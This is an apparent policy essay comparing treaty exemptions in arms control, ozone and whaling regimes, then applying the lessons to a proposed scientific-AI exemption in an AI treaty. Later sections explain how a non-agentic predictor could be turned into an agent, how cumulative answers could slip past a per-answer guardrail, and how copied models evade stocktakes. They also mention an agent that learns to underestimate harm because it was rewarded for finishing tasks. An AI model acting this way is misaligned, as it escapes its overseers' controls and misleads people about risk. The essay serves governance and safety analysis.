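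## What separated the exemptions that stayed narrow from those that did not

Governments kept military activity out of Antarctica partly because they had little use for it there. Low demand competes with almost every explanation based on how governments write and enforce a clause, so any comparison has to allow for it. Thirteen exemptions compare as follows:

| Exemption | Who decides | What the rules measure | Limit on amount | End date | Who checks | Outcome |
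|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian nuclear technology | Each state | Nuclear material | None | None | International inspectors | As drafters hoped in most countries; cover in a few, including Iraq |
| Peaceful nuclear explosions for other states | Nuclear-weapon states | Each explosion | None | None | International observers, never needed | Never used |
| Most dangerous chemical agents | Each state | Amount and purpose | One tonne per state | None | International inspectors | Narrow |
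| Chemicals for law enforcement | Each state | Types of tear gas held | None | None | Nobody routinely | Widened in 2002; narrowed by a vote in 2021 |
| Protective and peaceful biology | Each state | Nothing in practice | None | None | Nobody | Cover in several states; widened lawfully after 2001 |
| CFCs for inhalers | Parties together | Tonnes | Set in each decision | End of approved year | Expert panel | Narrow; ended in 2015 |
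| Methyl bromide on farms | Parties together | Tonnes | Set in each decision | End of approved year | Expert panel | Large at first; no requests in 2026 |
| Methyl bromide on traded goods | Each state | Tonnes | None | None | States report their own use | Widened in the United States |
| Ozone-destroying feedstock | Each state | Tonnes | None | None | States report their own use | Widened |
| Whales for research | Each state | Whales killed | None | Set by each state | Scientists who cannot block a permit; a court once | Widened; cover |
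| Peaceful activity in Antarctica | Each state, within named bans | What visitors can see | None | None | Other parties | Narrow |
| Mineral research in Antarctica | Each state | Nothing | None | None | Other parties, but rarely on ships | Probably cover for some prospecting |
| European Space Agency's peaceful purposes | Member states together | Nothing | None | None | Nobody | Widened through drift |

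Only three of these exemptions set a numerical limit on how much a state may make or hold. They cover dangerous chemical agents, inhalers and farm fumigation, and all three stayed small or shrank to nothing. Of the other ten, only those for peaceful nuclear explosions and peaceful activity in Antarctica have neither widened nor been used as cover for prohibited activity.

Inspection has a more mixed record. International inspectors visited Iraq's civilian nuclear sites throughout the 1980s while Iraq worked on a bomb. An exemption can stay narrow without an end date, as the one for dangerous chemical agents has.

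Governments accept a limit most easily when they want little of what it restricts, so this pattern could have appeared even if the limits had no effect. Comparing similar exemptions helps to show whether the limits or low demand explain it.

### Chemical and biological weapons

The chemical and biological treaties share the general purpose criterion, but only the chemical treaty adds caps and inspectors. Just 24 countries declare work with the most dangerous chemical agents, while much of the largest biological weapons programme in history operated under cover of the biological exemption. This difference looks like strong evidence for caps and inspection.

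However, biological programmes are also harder to detect than chemical ones. EUNPDC, a European Union network of disarmament institutes, explains in its teaching material that a militarily significant chemical programme needs industrial-scale plants and large stocks of munitions, which satellites can see. A biological programme has few features that are both unique to weapons work and easy for outsiders to detect, so inspectors with the same powers would probably have found less.

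The political circumstances also differed. According to Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* (2023), a political science study of arms control, negotiators left verification out of the biological treaty because the Soviet Union would not have accepted inspections on its territory. The Soviet Union accepted inspections for chemical weapons in 1987, and it no longer existed by the time the chemical treaty took effect.

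The Soviet Union also helped to write the weaker treaty. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014) reports that the Communist Party's Central Committee approved a massive expansion of the programme at the end of 1971. This was months after Soviet diplomats had presented a draft with no inspectors, and before anyone had signed the treaty. Soviet plans to cheat may therefore partly explain the lack of inspection, which also made cheating easier.

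Two exemptions within the chemical treaty can be compared without differences in date or membership. The law-enforcement exemption has no cap or routine inspection, and Russia's use of fentanyl derivatives in the 2002 theatre siege was arguably lawful under it. The exemption for sarin and similar agents has both a cap and routine inspection, and it has produced no comparable dispute. These safeguards may not fully explain the difference, because police forces around the world want tear gas and hardly anyone has a legitimate use for sarin.

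The caps and inspections probably helped, mainly by keeping declared work small. They did much less about undeclared weapons, such as the bombs Syria hid for more than a decade.

### Inhalers, feedstock and fumigated soil

The Montreal Protocol required yearly approval for CFCs in inhalers, and the approved amount fell from almost 14,000 tonnes to zero. It requires no such approval for ozone-depleting substances used as feedstock to make other chemicals. That use, weighted by each substance's potential to damage ozone, nearly doubled between 1998 and 2024.

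Comparing inhalers with feedstock is a poor test of yearly approval because the two uses differ in many other ways. Drug companies could develop inhalers without CFCs, whereas a chemical company that gave up its feedstock would need another way to make the same product. Feedstock also does much less damage per tonne, since most of it never reaches the air. If the parties had reviewed feedstock every year, they would probably have approved nearly all of it.

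Methyl bromide provides a better test. Farmers needed the parties' approval to use it, and their use under the exemption fell to zero. Companies that fumigate traded goods do not need approval, and their use has fallen by only about a fifth in recent years. But the two groups differ in more than approval, because an importing country may insist on methyl bromide for a shipment of logs.

Plant nurseries come closest to a fair comparison, because the chemical, the treaty and the purpose were all the same. Other countries ended soil fumigation in nurseries through the yearly review, but the United States avoided it by classifying the fumigation as quarantine treatment.

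This is the best evidence in the table that yearly approval reduces use. But it depends largely on one country, whose growers had also made by far the largest requests for methyl bromide for farm use. Use in American nurseries has apparently also fallen since 2009, without review.

### Whaling permits and essential uses

Japan could issue its own permits for research whaling, and its average research catch rose to 22 times the earlier rate after the moratorium. Governments could not approve their own exemptions for CFCs in inhalers, and those exemptions stayed much narrower.

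The governments also wanted different things. Those that requested CFCs generally accepted the phase-out and needed time to replace a medicine that used them. Japan wanted the whaling ban lifted, and a government that opposes a ban has good reason to use any exemption as much as it can. If Japan had needed the International Whaling Commission's approval, it would probably have killed fewer whales for research, but it might also have left the commission sooner.

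Letting governments judge their own use of an exemption does not by itself make that use grow. Under the whaling clause, Japan had the same freedom before the moratorium, when it killed only about 25 whales a year for research. Its research catch grew when the moratorium closed off commercial whaling. Governments also approve their own facilities for the most dangerous chemical agents, but the one-tonne cap limits what they can do with them.

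Joint approval does not always restrain an exemption. The European Space Agency's members decided together that "peaceful purposes" included defence, but they were approving something they wanted themselves. Joint approval works when some of the governments deciding do not share the applicant's interests, as when an inhaler company had to persuade governments that gained nothing from its sales.

### What an exemption contributes to a forbidden programme

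An exemption can give a forbidden programme material and skills. North Korea's supposed power reactor, for example, produced plutonium. An exemption can also provide cover, as when Iraq described a factory for biological agents as an animal feed plant. Some forbidden programmes use no exemption. Syria, for example, left bombs out of its declaration instead of claiming a permitted purpose for them.

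Diversion, false cover and secret sites each need a different remedy. Limits on enrichment or stockpiles reduce how much material a weapons programme can divert from civilian work. Comparing a factory's supplies with its stated purpose can show that the purpose is false. Neither measure will find an undeclared warehouse. That usually takes intelligence, a defector or inspectors with broad search powers.

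#### The Soviet biological programme

The Soviet biological programme would almost certainly have gone ahead without the exemption. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* dates the programme to the 1920s, about half a century before the treaty. Its leaders were willing to break the treaty's central ban, so a narrower exception would not have stopped them.

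The exemption gave Biopreparat its medical cover, which affected the form the programme took. Without it, Soviet leaders might have put more of the work in closed military sites. The programme might then have been smaller, but its sites would also have been harder to visit.

A ban on all work with dangerous microbes would have removed peaceful research as a cover for weapons work, but it would also have stopped vaccine research in every country that obeyed it.

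#### Iraq's nuclear programme

Iraq's case is less certain. Iraq hid its main enrichment projects rather than declaring them as civilian work, and the projects used material that inspectors did not count. Its leaders expected nuclear weapons to transform the balance of power, so they would probably have tried to build a bomb anyway.

Civilian nuclear cooperation made it easier for Iraq to start a weapons programme by giving it trained scientists, laboratories and reactor fuel. In 1990 Iraq planned to turn that fuel into a bomb, a crash effort that would have been impossible without it. In a 1957 report quoted by Vaynman and Volpe, the CIA wrote that a country with a fairly large civilian programme needed relatively little further investment to start a weapons programme.

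Nuclear trade helped the Indian and Iraqi nuclear programs more than the wording of the Non-Proliferation Treaty did. India obtained a reactor and made a nuclear explosive without ever joining the treaty. A narrower right to nuclear technology would have slowed Iraq only if suppliers had also refused to sell to countries outside the treaty.

### How easily inspectors can tell uses apart

Caps and inspection seem to help, but governments accept them for some technologies and not others. Vaynman and Volpe attribute this difference to two features of the technology.

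They call the first factor distinguishability, meaning how easily an outsider can tell a military use from a civilian one. A battleship is easy to tell from a cargo ship, but the same enrichment plant can supply a power station or a bomb. If the uses look alike, other governments need closer inspection to detect cheating.

The second is integration, or how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspections may expose more secrets when a technology is widely used. Few industries use nuclear reactors, so an inspector at a reactor learns little about the rest of the economy. An inspector in a drone factory might learn about many other weapons and products.

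| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Few obstacles to agreement | Agreement with little or no inspection |
| Hard to tell apart | Agreement with close inspection | Agreement very unlikely |

To test this, Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 technologies, dividing some into periods because they changed over time, for a total of 29 cases. By their own assessment, 23 strongly support the theory, one supports it moderately and five are neutral.

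Long-range rockets are one of the best cases because space rockets and missiles became easier to tell apart over time. In 1964 the Soviet Union used the same rockets and launch sites for space flights and nuclear missiles. The United States demanded inspections of both as part of a missile freeze, the Soviet Union refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s, missiles were in underground silos and space rockets had become larger and visibly different. American negotiators stopped demanding inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits.

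A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. The United States and the Soviet Union tried and failed three times between 1978 and 1989 to ban anti-satellite weapons. A 1984 American report said that checking compliance with a complete ban would require inspections that might reveal an unacceptable amount of secret information.

The theory fits several of the exemptions well. Civilian nuclear technology is hard to distinguish from weapons work but has few other uses, and governments accepted close inspection of it. The 1976 treaty on peaceful nuclear explosions also allowed foreign observers with instruments at the largest groups of blasts. In Antarctica, visitors can recognise a military base and research stations hold few secrets, so open inspection is easy and carries little risk.

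Chemical and biological weapons fit this pattern less well. Vaynman and Volpe rate both technologies as little used by armed forces, widely used by civilian industry, and hard to separate into military and civilian uses, yet only the chemical weapons treaty has inspectors. They attribute the difference to industry attitudes. Chemical companies were used to government inspection and had relatively few new secrets, while biotechnology companies had valuable discoveries to protect.

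Objections from the biotechnology industry may help to explain why governments failed to add inspections to the biological treaty in 2001, but not why the treaty lacked them in 1972. The industry hardly existed then, as genetic engineering began the following year. Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that other factors mattered, including an American belief that the Soviet Union had little reason to cheat.

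Vaynman has since argued, in a 2026 book, that political change at home can persuade governments to risk a closely inspected agreement even when they expect deception. This fits the Soviet decision to accept chemical inspections in 1987, when Mikhail Gorbachev was changing Soviet policy but chemical plants were no easier to tell apart than before.

### How much inspection a government can tolerate

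*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that inspectors need enough access to detect cheating, but what they see may help an enemy attack the government being inspected. An agreement is possible only if some level of access lets one side detect cheating without making the other too vulnerable.

Their model has one state that might secretly arm and another that watches it. Leaving out the discounting of future benefits, secret arming does not pay if:

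[λ + τ × (1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

λ is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds in one period, and τ is the chance that the other side detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the benefit the cheater would lose from the agreement, G is the gain from arming successfully, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is the expected penalty for cheating, and the right side is the expected profit.

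Suppose an attempt has a 20% chance of success and costs 2 units, success is worth 100, and the agreement is worth 30. The agreement then holds only if inspectors have at least a 50% chance of detecting an unfinished attempt. If success were worth 150, they would need about a 92% chance.

In the model, access also has an upper limit. If inspectors learn too much, their government may prefer to use the information in an attack or an arms race rather than keep the agreement. In the first example, no agreement can work if that limit is below 50%.

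Coe and Vaynman find evidence for this in three periods:

- **Iraq after 1991.** Iraq had suspended its banned programmes by 1996 but still obstructed inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces and security service. These places could have hidden weapons work, but they also held information about how to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated the inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons.
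- **The 1920s and 1930s.** The great powers limited battleships, which spies could count in the shipyards. They failed to limit armies and air forces, which would have required inspections. Britain feared that inspectors would discover how weak its defences were.
- **The Cold War.** Early talks on medium-range missiles failed partly because both sides feared inspections at any site. The 1987 treaty succeeded with narrower access, including a sensor that could identify a banned missile leaving a factory without revealing the design of permitted ones.

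The problem is important because the arms races in these periods account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. This figure does not prove that fear of inspection caused every failure.

The theory fits many of the cases in the table. Visits to Russia's biological sites in the 1990s stopped before Western experts reached the military laboratories. Under the Montreal Protocol, scientists detected illegal CFC-11 by measuring the air, so nobody had to open a factory to foreign inspectors.

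Whaling does not fit either theory, because the problem there was a lack of authority to stop the permits, not a lack of information. Both theories explain what inspectors are allowed to see better than whether anyone acts on it.

They also do not explain how wide an exemption should be. Coe and Vaynman mention the issue in a footnote about armies between the world wars. Governments could have made military vehicles easier to detect by banning all motor vehicles, including civilian ones, but the loss to the civilian economy might have been too great. Banning peaceful nuclear explosions caused little civilian loss, since few countries still wanted them, and it made a complete test ban easier to check.

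### Exemptions as the price of membership

Drafters often defend a broad exemption by arguing that countries would not join without it. Lee and Nacht (2020) describe the Non-Proliferation Treaty this way, with members accepting inspection in return for a promise of help with civilian nuclear technology.

*Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman, 2015) gives a reason such a bargain may be necessary. The United States and the Soviet Union could force some countries to comply, but forcing most of them would have taken too many resources. They needed the majority to comply willingly so that they could concentrate on forcing the rest.

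There is good evidence that governments value these rights. In 2004, Australia, Canada and South Africa were among the governments unwilling to give up the option of making nuclear fuel, even in return for a reliable supply of it. Japan left the whaling convention after research whaling became harder to defend and its request to resume commercial whaling failed.

An offer of peaceful benefits has not always been enough to bring states into a treaty. India never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty despite its promise of peaceful nuclear explosions, and Argentina and Brazil stayed out for more than two decades. China demanded a similar exemption in the test-ban treaty but settled for much less.

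Countries also join the treaty for other reasons. Bell and colleagues (2023) list countries that the United States coerced or persuaded to abandon nuclear programmes, including West Germany, South Korea, Sweden and Taiwan, and note that it also persuaded reluctant states to join the treaty. Scholars disagree about how much pressure mattered. In a 2024 H-Diplo/RJISSF discussion, Miller argues that Rebecca Davis Gibbons, who has written a book on American leadership in non-proliferation, understates the role of coercion.

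Inspection can also be a benefit of membership. According to Vaynman and Volpe, West German officials worried in 1967 that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets. But the officials also saw that inspections would show the Soviets that West Germany was not secretly building a bomb, which would give the Soviets less reason to attack.

The chemical treaty has tighter exemptions than the biological one but slightly more parties, 193 compared with 190. This rough comparison does not prove that strict rules never keep countries out, because most governments join both treaties and the chemical treaty came after the Cold War. It does suggest that drafters can limit the most dangerous activities without losing many members, as long as ordinary industry can continue. A treaty that banned chlorine, for example, would probably have far fewer parties.

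### What thirteen cases cannot settle

The link between numerical limits and good results looks strong at first. If the explosions that never happened count as a good result, five of the thirteen exemptions have a good record, including all three with numerical limits. If the five good records had been distributed at random, all three limited exemptions would have had one only about 3.5% of the time.

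That figure overstates the evidence because the cases are not independent. Two of the three limited exemptions come from the Montreal Protocol, and many of the same governments negotiated several of the treaties. Dividing the exemptions differently would also change the figure. For example, the right to nuclear technology could count as two cases, one for reactors and one for fuel-making.

These exemptions are also well known because they succeeded or failed conspicuously. Less famous ones might follow a different pattern.

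Undiscovered abuse is a greater problem because it makes an abused exemption look successful. A similar table made in 1988 would have listed Iraq's civilian nuclear programme as a success. The main evidence against the biological exemption at that time would have been an anthrax outbreak whose cause experts still disputed.

Most of the known abuses came to light when the government responsible lost a war or lost power. Inspectors entered Iraq after its defeat. Russian officials admitted the Soviet programme as the Soviet Union collapsed, South African scientists testified after apartheid, and Syria's hidden bombs were discovered after Assad fled. A stable government that used an exemption as cover would be much less likely to appear in the table.

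## What the record implies for a scientific AI exemption

An AI treaty would raise the same questions as older arms control treaties: who approves exempt work, how much they may approve, and for how long. Several proposals already contain answers, although none was written with Scientist AI in mind.

### Exemptions in existing proposals

The most detailed drafts come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants governments to halt work towards superintelligence (AI that surpasses people at every thinking task). *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, relies on training compute thresholds, which limit the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) a developer may use to train a model.

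| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Under 10²² FLOP | No oversight |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Report in advance; 30 days of silence from the treaty's agency counts as approval |
| Over 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban |

The draft also bans using more than 10²³ FLOP to further train an existing model. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take about a week to perform 10²² FLOP and about two years to perform 10²⁴.

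These bands resemble the Chemical Weapons Convention's rules for its most dangerous chemicals, which also exempt very small amounts from declaration and cap each country's total at one tonne. No vote can let a country exceed that cap, but two-thirds of the AI agency's 15-member council could approve "specific carveouts" above 10²⁴ FLOP for uses such as medical technology, if the director-general considered them safe. Such a carve-out is close to a nomination under the Montreal Protocol because other governments have to agree to it, but it needs no stated quantity or end date, so it could last indefinitely.

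The draft also avoids the chemical treaty's difficulty with proving intent, because it treats any unauthorised training above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer's stated purpose.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's November 2025 report (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), proposes that a technical body grant carve-outs, which either the United States or China could veto. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the training site, and could use only techniques on an approved list. (The report's commentary still describes these runs as needing to be reported but not approved.) Like the Non-Proliferation Treaty, this arrangement would give a few powerful states a special position. The United States and China would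 each have little reason to be lenient with the other's companies, which should keep approvals strict. But an institute in Brazil would need permission from two governments whose companies might compete with it.

The 2026 conference version by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues omits the treaty text, which is in the longer report. It describes the carve-outs as covering "application-specific" AI, where the report had "narrow" AI, and acknowledges that the agreement would give up some beneficial capabilities. Neither term fits Bengio's Scientist AI, which is supposed to answer questions about almost anything, unlike a model that only predicts whether a molecule is toxic. Scientist AI would have to qualify under the treaty text's catch-all for other activities that the director-general considers safe.

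Even if LawZero got an exemption for a large training run, it could still be forbidden to develop the new training method that Scientist AI depends on. *Article VIII* of the web draft restricts research on better training methods and on kinds of AI other than machine learning, and lets the agency decide which of this research to monitor and which to ban.

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, grades AI by its autonomy, generality and intelligence. Developers of systems that rate highly on all three would have to guarantee safety in advance and pay for any harm, even if they had not been negligent. "Tool AI", which avoids that combination, would get lighter rules and protection from this liability, but would still be subject to the hard caps Aguirre wants on the computing used to train and run AI.

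Aguirre's scheme resembles the chemical treaty's schedules, which match oversight to danger. It suits Scientist AI better than MIRI's carve-outs do, since it allows a system to be general and intelligent as long as it has little autonomy. However, a model's autonomy, unlike a chemical's structure, can change after classification if somebody connects the model to new software.

### When a predictor becomes an agent

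A neural network that rates chess moves is only a classifier, but combining it with a few lines of code that always play the highest-rated move produces a chess player without changing the network.

Critics of Scientist AI think the same would happen with any strong predictor. Software could list the possible actions, ask the predictor how likely each one is to achieve a goal, carry out the best and start again:

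chosen action = the action with the highest P(goal | action, data)

The predictor may have no goal of its own, but the whole system pursues one, and a better predictor makes the system better at pursuing it.

Bengio and colleagues accept in their 2026 safety case that their guarantees do not prevent this use. Their main reply is that the goal's location matters. An ordinary language model may acquire goals that nobody chose and nobody can find among its billions of numbers, whereas the goal of a system built around the Predictor would be in code that auditors can read.

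Suppose an agent freeing up disk space at a hospital has to judge whether deleting an old backup would cause harm. If its developers had rewarded it for finishing tasks, it might have learned to underestimate the harm. The Predictor's training never rewards it for finishing tasks, so it has no such incentive. This is an advantage over most agents, but it does not make the code around the Predictor safe.

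Their second reply is that much useful work does not require an agent trained by reward. Bengio and colleagues argued in 2025 that a system can use probabilities to design experiments without such training. The 2026 paper also allows database searches and simulations, provided their results only improve the answer to the current question.

They also rely on the guardrail, which blocks an answer if releasing it rather than withholding it would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by at least a set amount. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)).

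For example, if releasing an answer would raise the risk from 1% to 2%, the log-odds would rise by about 0.7, and a guardrail with a limit of 0.5 would block the answer. But ten answers that each added 0.4 would all pass, and if their effects added up, the risk would rise from 1% to about 36%. Bengio and colleagues recognise this problem and require developers to show that the whole series of answers stays safe, but they leave the method to later work.

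Some supporters expect the Predictor to be part of an agent from the start. *AI Safety* (2026) describes a design in which agentic software proposes an action, such as installing a patch, and the Predictor forecasts the consequences. The paper recommends adding independent verification and operational controls.

Bengio and colleagues answer the worry that the Predictor might deceive its users better than they answer the worry that someone who obtained a copy could connect it to software with no guardrail. An exemption should therefore apply to a complete system, including the software around the model and the actions open to it, rather than to "non-agentic models". It should end if the owner connects the model to anything else.

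### How close the permitted system is to the forbidden one

Peaceful work can cover much of the work needed for a weapon. Reactor fuel enriched to 4%, for example, has already had about two-thirds of the enrichment work needed for a bomb.

Suppose a developer trains a predictor with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and a further 5 × 10²¹ would turn it into a capable agent. The permitted run would account for 99.9% of the computing. The If Anyone Builds It draft would not require a report on the second run, and 16 H100 chips, few enough to escape monitoring, could finish it in about four days at full speed. These figures are invented, and the computing needed would depend on the model and the task. A developer who instead wrote software to act on the predictor's answers would not need to train it further.

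A peaceful nuclear explosive is even closer to a weapon, because it is already a bomb. A predictor still needs software and access to something it can affect. But because it needs only those, it is more like the explosive than like reactor fuel, which cannot become a bomb without an enrichment or reprocessing plant. Governments might still keep such an exemption if they wanted it enough, as they have with enrichment.

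The comparison with uranium fails in one important way, because people can copy software. If a thief copies a model, the original is still there, so a nuclear-style stocktake would find nothing missing. Nobody can be sure of recovering every copy.

The unused service for peaceful nuclear explosions would have kept the device out of the customer's hands, which suggests a partial remedy. A secure host could keep the AI model and give scientists only its answers. The host could also notice a customer who kept asking what to do next. It could not protect against misuse by its own government, so foreign inspectors would need access to the host.

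### Whether civilian and military AI can be separated

Peaceful and harmful uses can overlap closely. In drug discovery, a model that predicts toxicity helps chemists avoid poisonous compounds, but it could also help someone find them.

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025) argues that AI is harder to limit than nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, partly because civilian and military AI are inseparable, barriers to entry are low, and AI lacks substitutes. As evidence that competition defeats restraint, the paper cites the war in Ukraine, where both sides went from using dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years. That shows how armies behave during a war, but it is weak evidence about whether governments could supervise a medical model in peacetime.

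The usual reply is that regulators can control the hardware without separating the uses. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives three reasons. Large training runs need sites that consume a lot of power, exporting countries can withhold advanced chips, and the number of operations is measurable. In these respects, computing resembles uranium more than microbes.

This is a good argument for a cap, but counting operations does not show what they are for. Ansari points out that power use alone is not enough to distinguish AI training from molecular dynamics, simulations of how molecules move, which drug researchers also run on large computers. The tools a treaty would most need, such as tamper-resistant meters on chips and cryptographic proof of what a run trained, are also the least developed.

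A treaty can set some limits on a technology even when its peaceful and military uses cannot be separated. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, bans the use of chlorine as a weapon. But that ban did not stop the chlorine attack on Douma, and a similar failure would defeat the purpose of a treaty meant to prevent even one catastrophic AI system.

### One application under five designs

Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and a public research institute wants to use 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train a model that predicts which molecules might treat a disease and which would damage the liver. The model would answer chemists' questions but could not order chemicals or operate laboratory equipment.

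| Design | What happens to the application | What the design could catch | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared right | The institute declares the run and starts | Chips or runs missing from the declaration | A larger run under the same label |
| Bare purpose criterion | Its government decides whether the run fits the purpose | Data or computing that make no sense for drug discovery | Abuse at sites nobody may inspect |
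| Purpose with a cap | The run starts if it fits the purpose and the cap | Any run over the cap | Conversion into an agent with little computing |
| Yearly nomination | Other governments approve, reduce or reject it | Inflated requests and adequate substitutes | Misuse of the model after the approved year |
| Self-judged permit | Its own government signs | Little, unless a court can review the permit | Growth in the number and size of permits |

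A declared right would be the quickest option for the institute and would give its country the most latency. The institute could lawfully keep buying chips and hiring engineers, and would later be able to train a powerful agent in a few months.

With a purpose criterion, inspectors could compare the institute's materials with its stated aim, as UN inspectors did with Iraq's 39 tonnes of bacterial nutrients. A drug model needs molecular structures and laboratory results. If most of the training data were recordings of people using computers, the institute would have to explain why. But inspectors would need the right to see the data, and the biological treaty gives nobody a comparable right.

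A cap would need less judgement. If it allowed 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP per run and 10²⁵ FLOP per country each year, the institute would use half of its country's allowance. Inspectors who found a run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP could establish a breach without deciding what the run was for. The cap would not prevent anyone from converting an approved model into an agent, so the rules should require a report on any later training of that model, however small.

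Under yearly nomination, the institute would first have to persuade its own government, and then independent experts would examine the request. They might find that an existing model could do some of the work and recommend 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP instead. This is the strictest of the five designs, but it fits AI less well than inhalers. An inhaler's propellant is used up, while a trained model remains after the permission ends, so the approval would have to specify who keeps the model and who may run it.

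A year's wait is also long in AI. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. If that continued, a request that was accurate in January could be three times as large as needed by the next January.

A permit that each government judged for itself would not hinder the institute, but it also would not stop a government from training agents and calling the project drug discovery. A government that opposed the AI limits would have the same incentive to stretch the exemption as Japan had after the whaling moratorium.

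#### Applying the whaling court's test

In the whaling case, the judges asked whether a programme's design and implementation were reasonable for its stated scientific aims. The same test could work for AI, whichever of the five designs a treaty used.

Suppose the institute has already made two small trial runs. The model misjudged 20% of test molecules after 10²² FLOP and 16% after 10²³, so the error fell by a fifth when the computing rose tenfold. If that pattern continued:

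error = 20% × 0.8^k, where k = log₁₀(FLOP) − 22

The error would be 12.8% at 10²⁴ FLOP, the most the treaty allows without an exemption, and about 11% at 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. In a search through 100,000 molecules, the larger run would result in about 1,850 fewer mistakes.

The institute would have to explain why those 1,850 mistakes matter. It could show, for instance, that each one leads to an expensive laboratory test or causes chemists to discard a useful drug. Its case would be much weaker if it had chosen 5 × 10²⁴ because that was the most its computers could do in a year. Japan had similar trouble justifying its target of 850 minke whales.

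Reviewers would also ask whether the institute had tried better data or a more specialised model, much as the judges asked about non-lethal research. They would want an end date, intermediate targets and predictions that other laboratories could check. If the institute kept using less computing than it requested, it should have to revise its plan. It could sell access to the model, but it could not use the income to justify a larger run.

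An AI treaty would need to apply the test before training starts and again before anyone uses the model for a new purpose. The whaling case took almost four years, during which Japan kept killing whales, but the court could still stop the next season's hunt. A judgment four years after a training run would come too late, because copies of the model might be anywhere.

### Objections to the comparison with arms control

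*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison object that AI has uses throughout the economy, is hard to detect, comes largely from private developers and changes quickly.

The most damaging objection to an exemption is that AI has no stable unit of quantity. A tonne of sarin is as deadly in 2026 as it was in 1997. But if the computing needed for a given AI ability fell by two-thirds each year, a fixed cap on computing would, after five years, allow a model that would originally have needed 243 times the cap. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven.

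Numerical limits have one of the better records among the older exemptions, but more efficient training methods could weaken a cap on computing power. MIRI proposes restricting research into such methods and letting officials lower the thresholds. That might keep the cap effective, but it would extend the treaty from large computers to the work of individual researchers. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit abilities directly, but nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it.

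The objection that private companies develop AI is weaker. Governments have often applied treaties to companies through national law, as the United States did with the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1998. The Montreal Protocol also limited the CFCs used by inhaler makers, which were private companies.

A more serious objection is that a strict non-agentic exemption might delay some treatments. AI agents already do much scientific work, including writing code, searching the literature and running experiments. Suppose the institute's model suggests 100 molecules, a laboratory tests them, and the results determine the next 100. An agent could manage this cycle day and night, but under the exemption a chemist would have to approve each batch.

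Bengio and colleagues reply that people or audited code can manage the cycle while the Predictor only answers questions. But if code manages it without people, the whole system is an agent again. The exemption would therefore preserve more of the benefit as it moved closer to what the treaty forbids. Regulators would need to compare the two approaches on real research, but they cannot do so yet because the safety case contains no measurements from a trained Scientist AI.

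Hatz argues that comparing AI with nuclear weapons can be useful even where the technologies differ, because we learn something by finding out that a nuclear policy would not work for AI. For example, stocktaking would not reveal that a model had been copied.

### When the limits should end

An exemption matters less if the main limits are temporary. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examined agreements ranging from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to the Paris Agreement on climate change and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole treaty once it had achieved its purpose.

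Finke considers an agreement signed by the NATO countries and China to cap the computing used to train AI, and compares several conditions for raising the cap. A fixed date is easy to check but is little evidence of whether AI has become safer. A period without serious accidents is also weak evidence, because more powerful systems might still be dangerous, and someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause accidents on purpose. Progress in safety research and in society's readiness for AI would be more informative, but governments would find it harder to agree on how to measure it.

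The paper recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A country could leave on four months' notice because of extraordinary events, such as a non-member starting to catch up. Finke bases the notice period on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, which took about four months. A capability ceiling might avoid the need for conditions for relaxing the limits, but Finke notes that nobody has defined levels of capability in a way that developers could not get around.

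The five-year limit would make the agreement easier for governments to sign, but a government that disliked it could wait for it to expire. The ban on Antarctic mining, by contrast, continues unless the parties agree to lift it. An AI agreement that continued by default would be safer if the danger remained, but it would also give governments that expected large benefits more reason to stretch a scientific exemption.

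Exempt research could help the parties decide. If a Scientist AI performed well in outside tests and attempts to turn it into an agent failed, that would be evidence of the kind of progress Finke has in mind. The treaty could require exempt developers to give their training records and test results, including failures, to the organisation that proposes the conditions.
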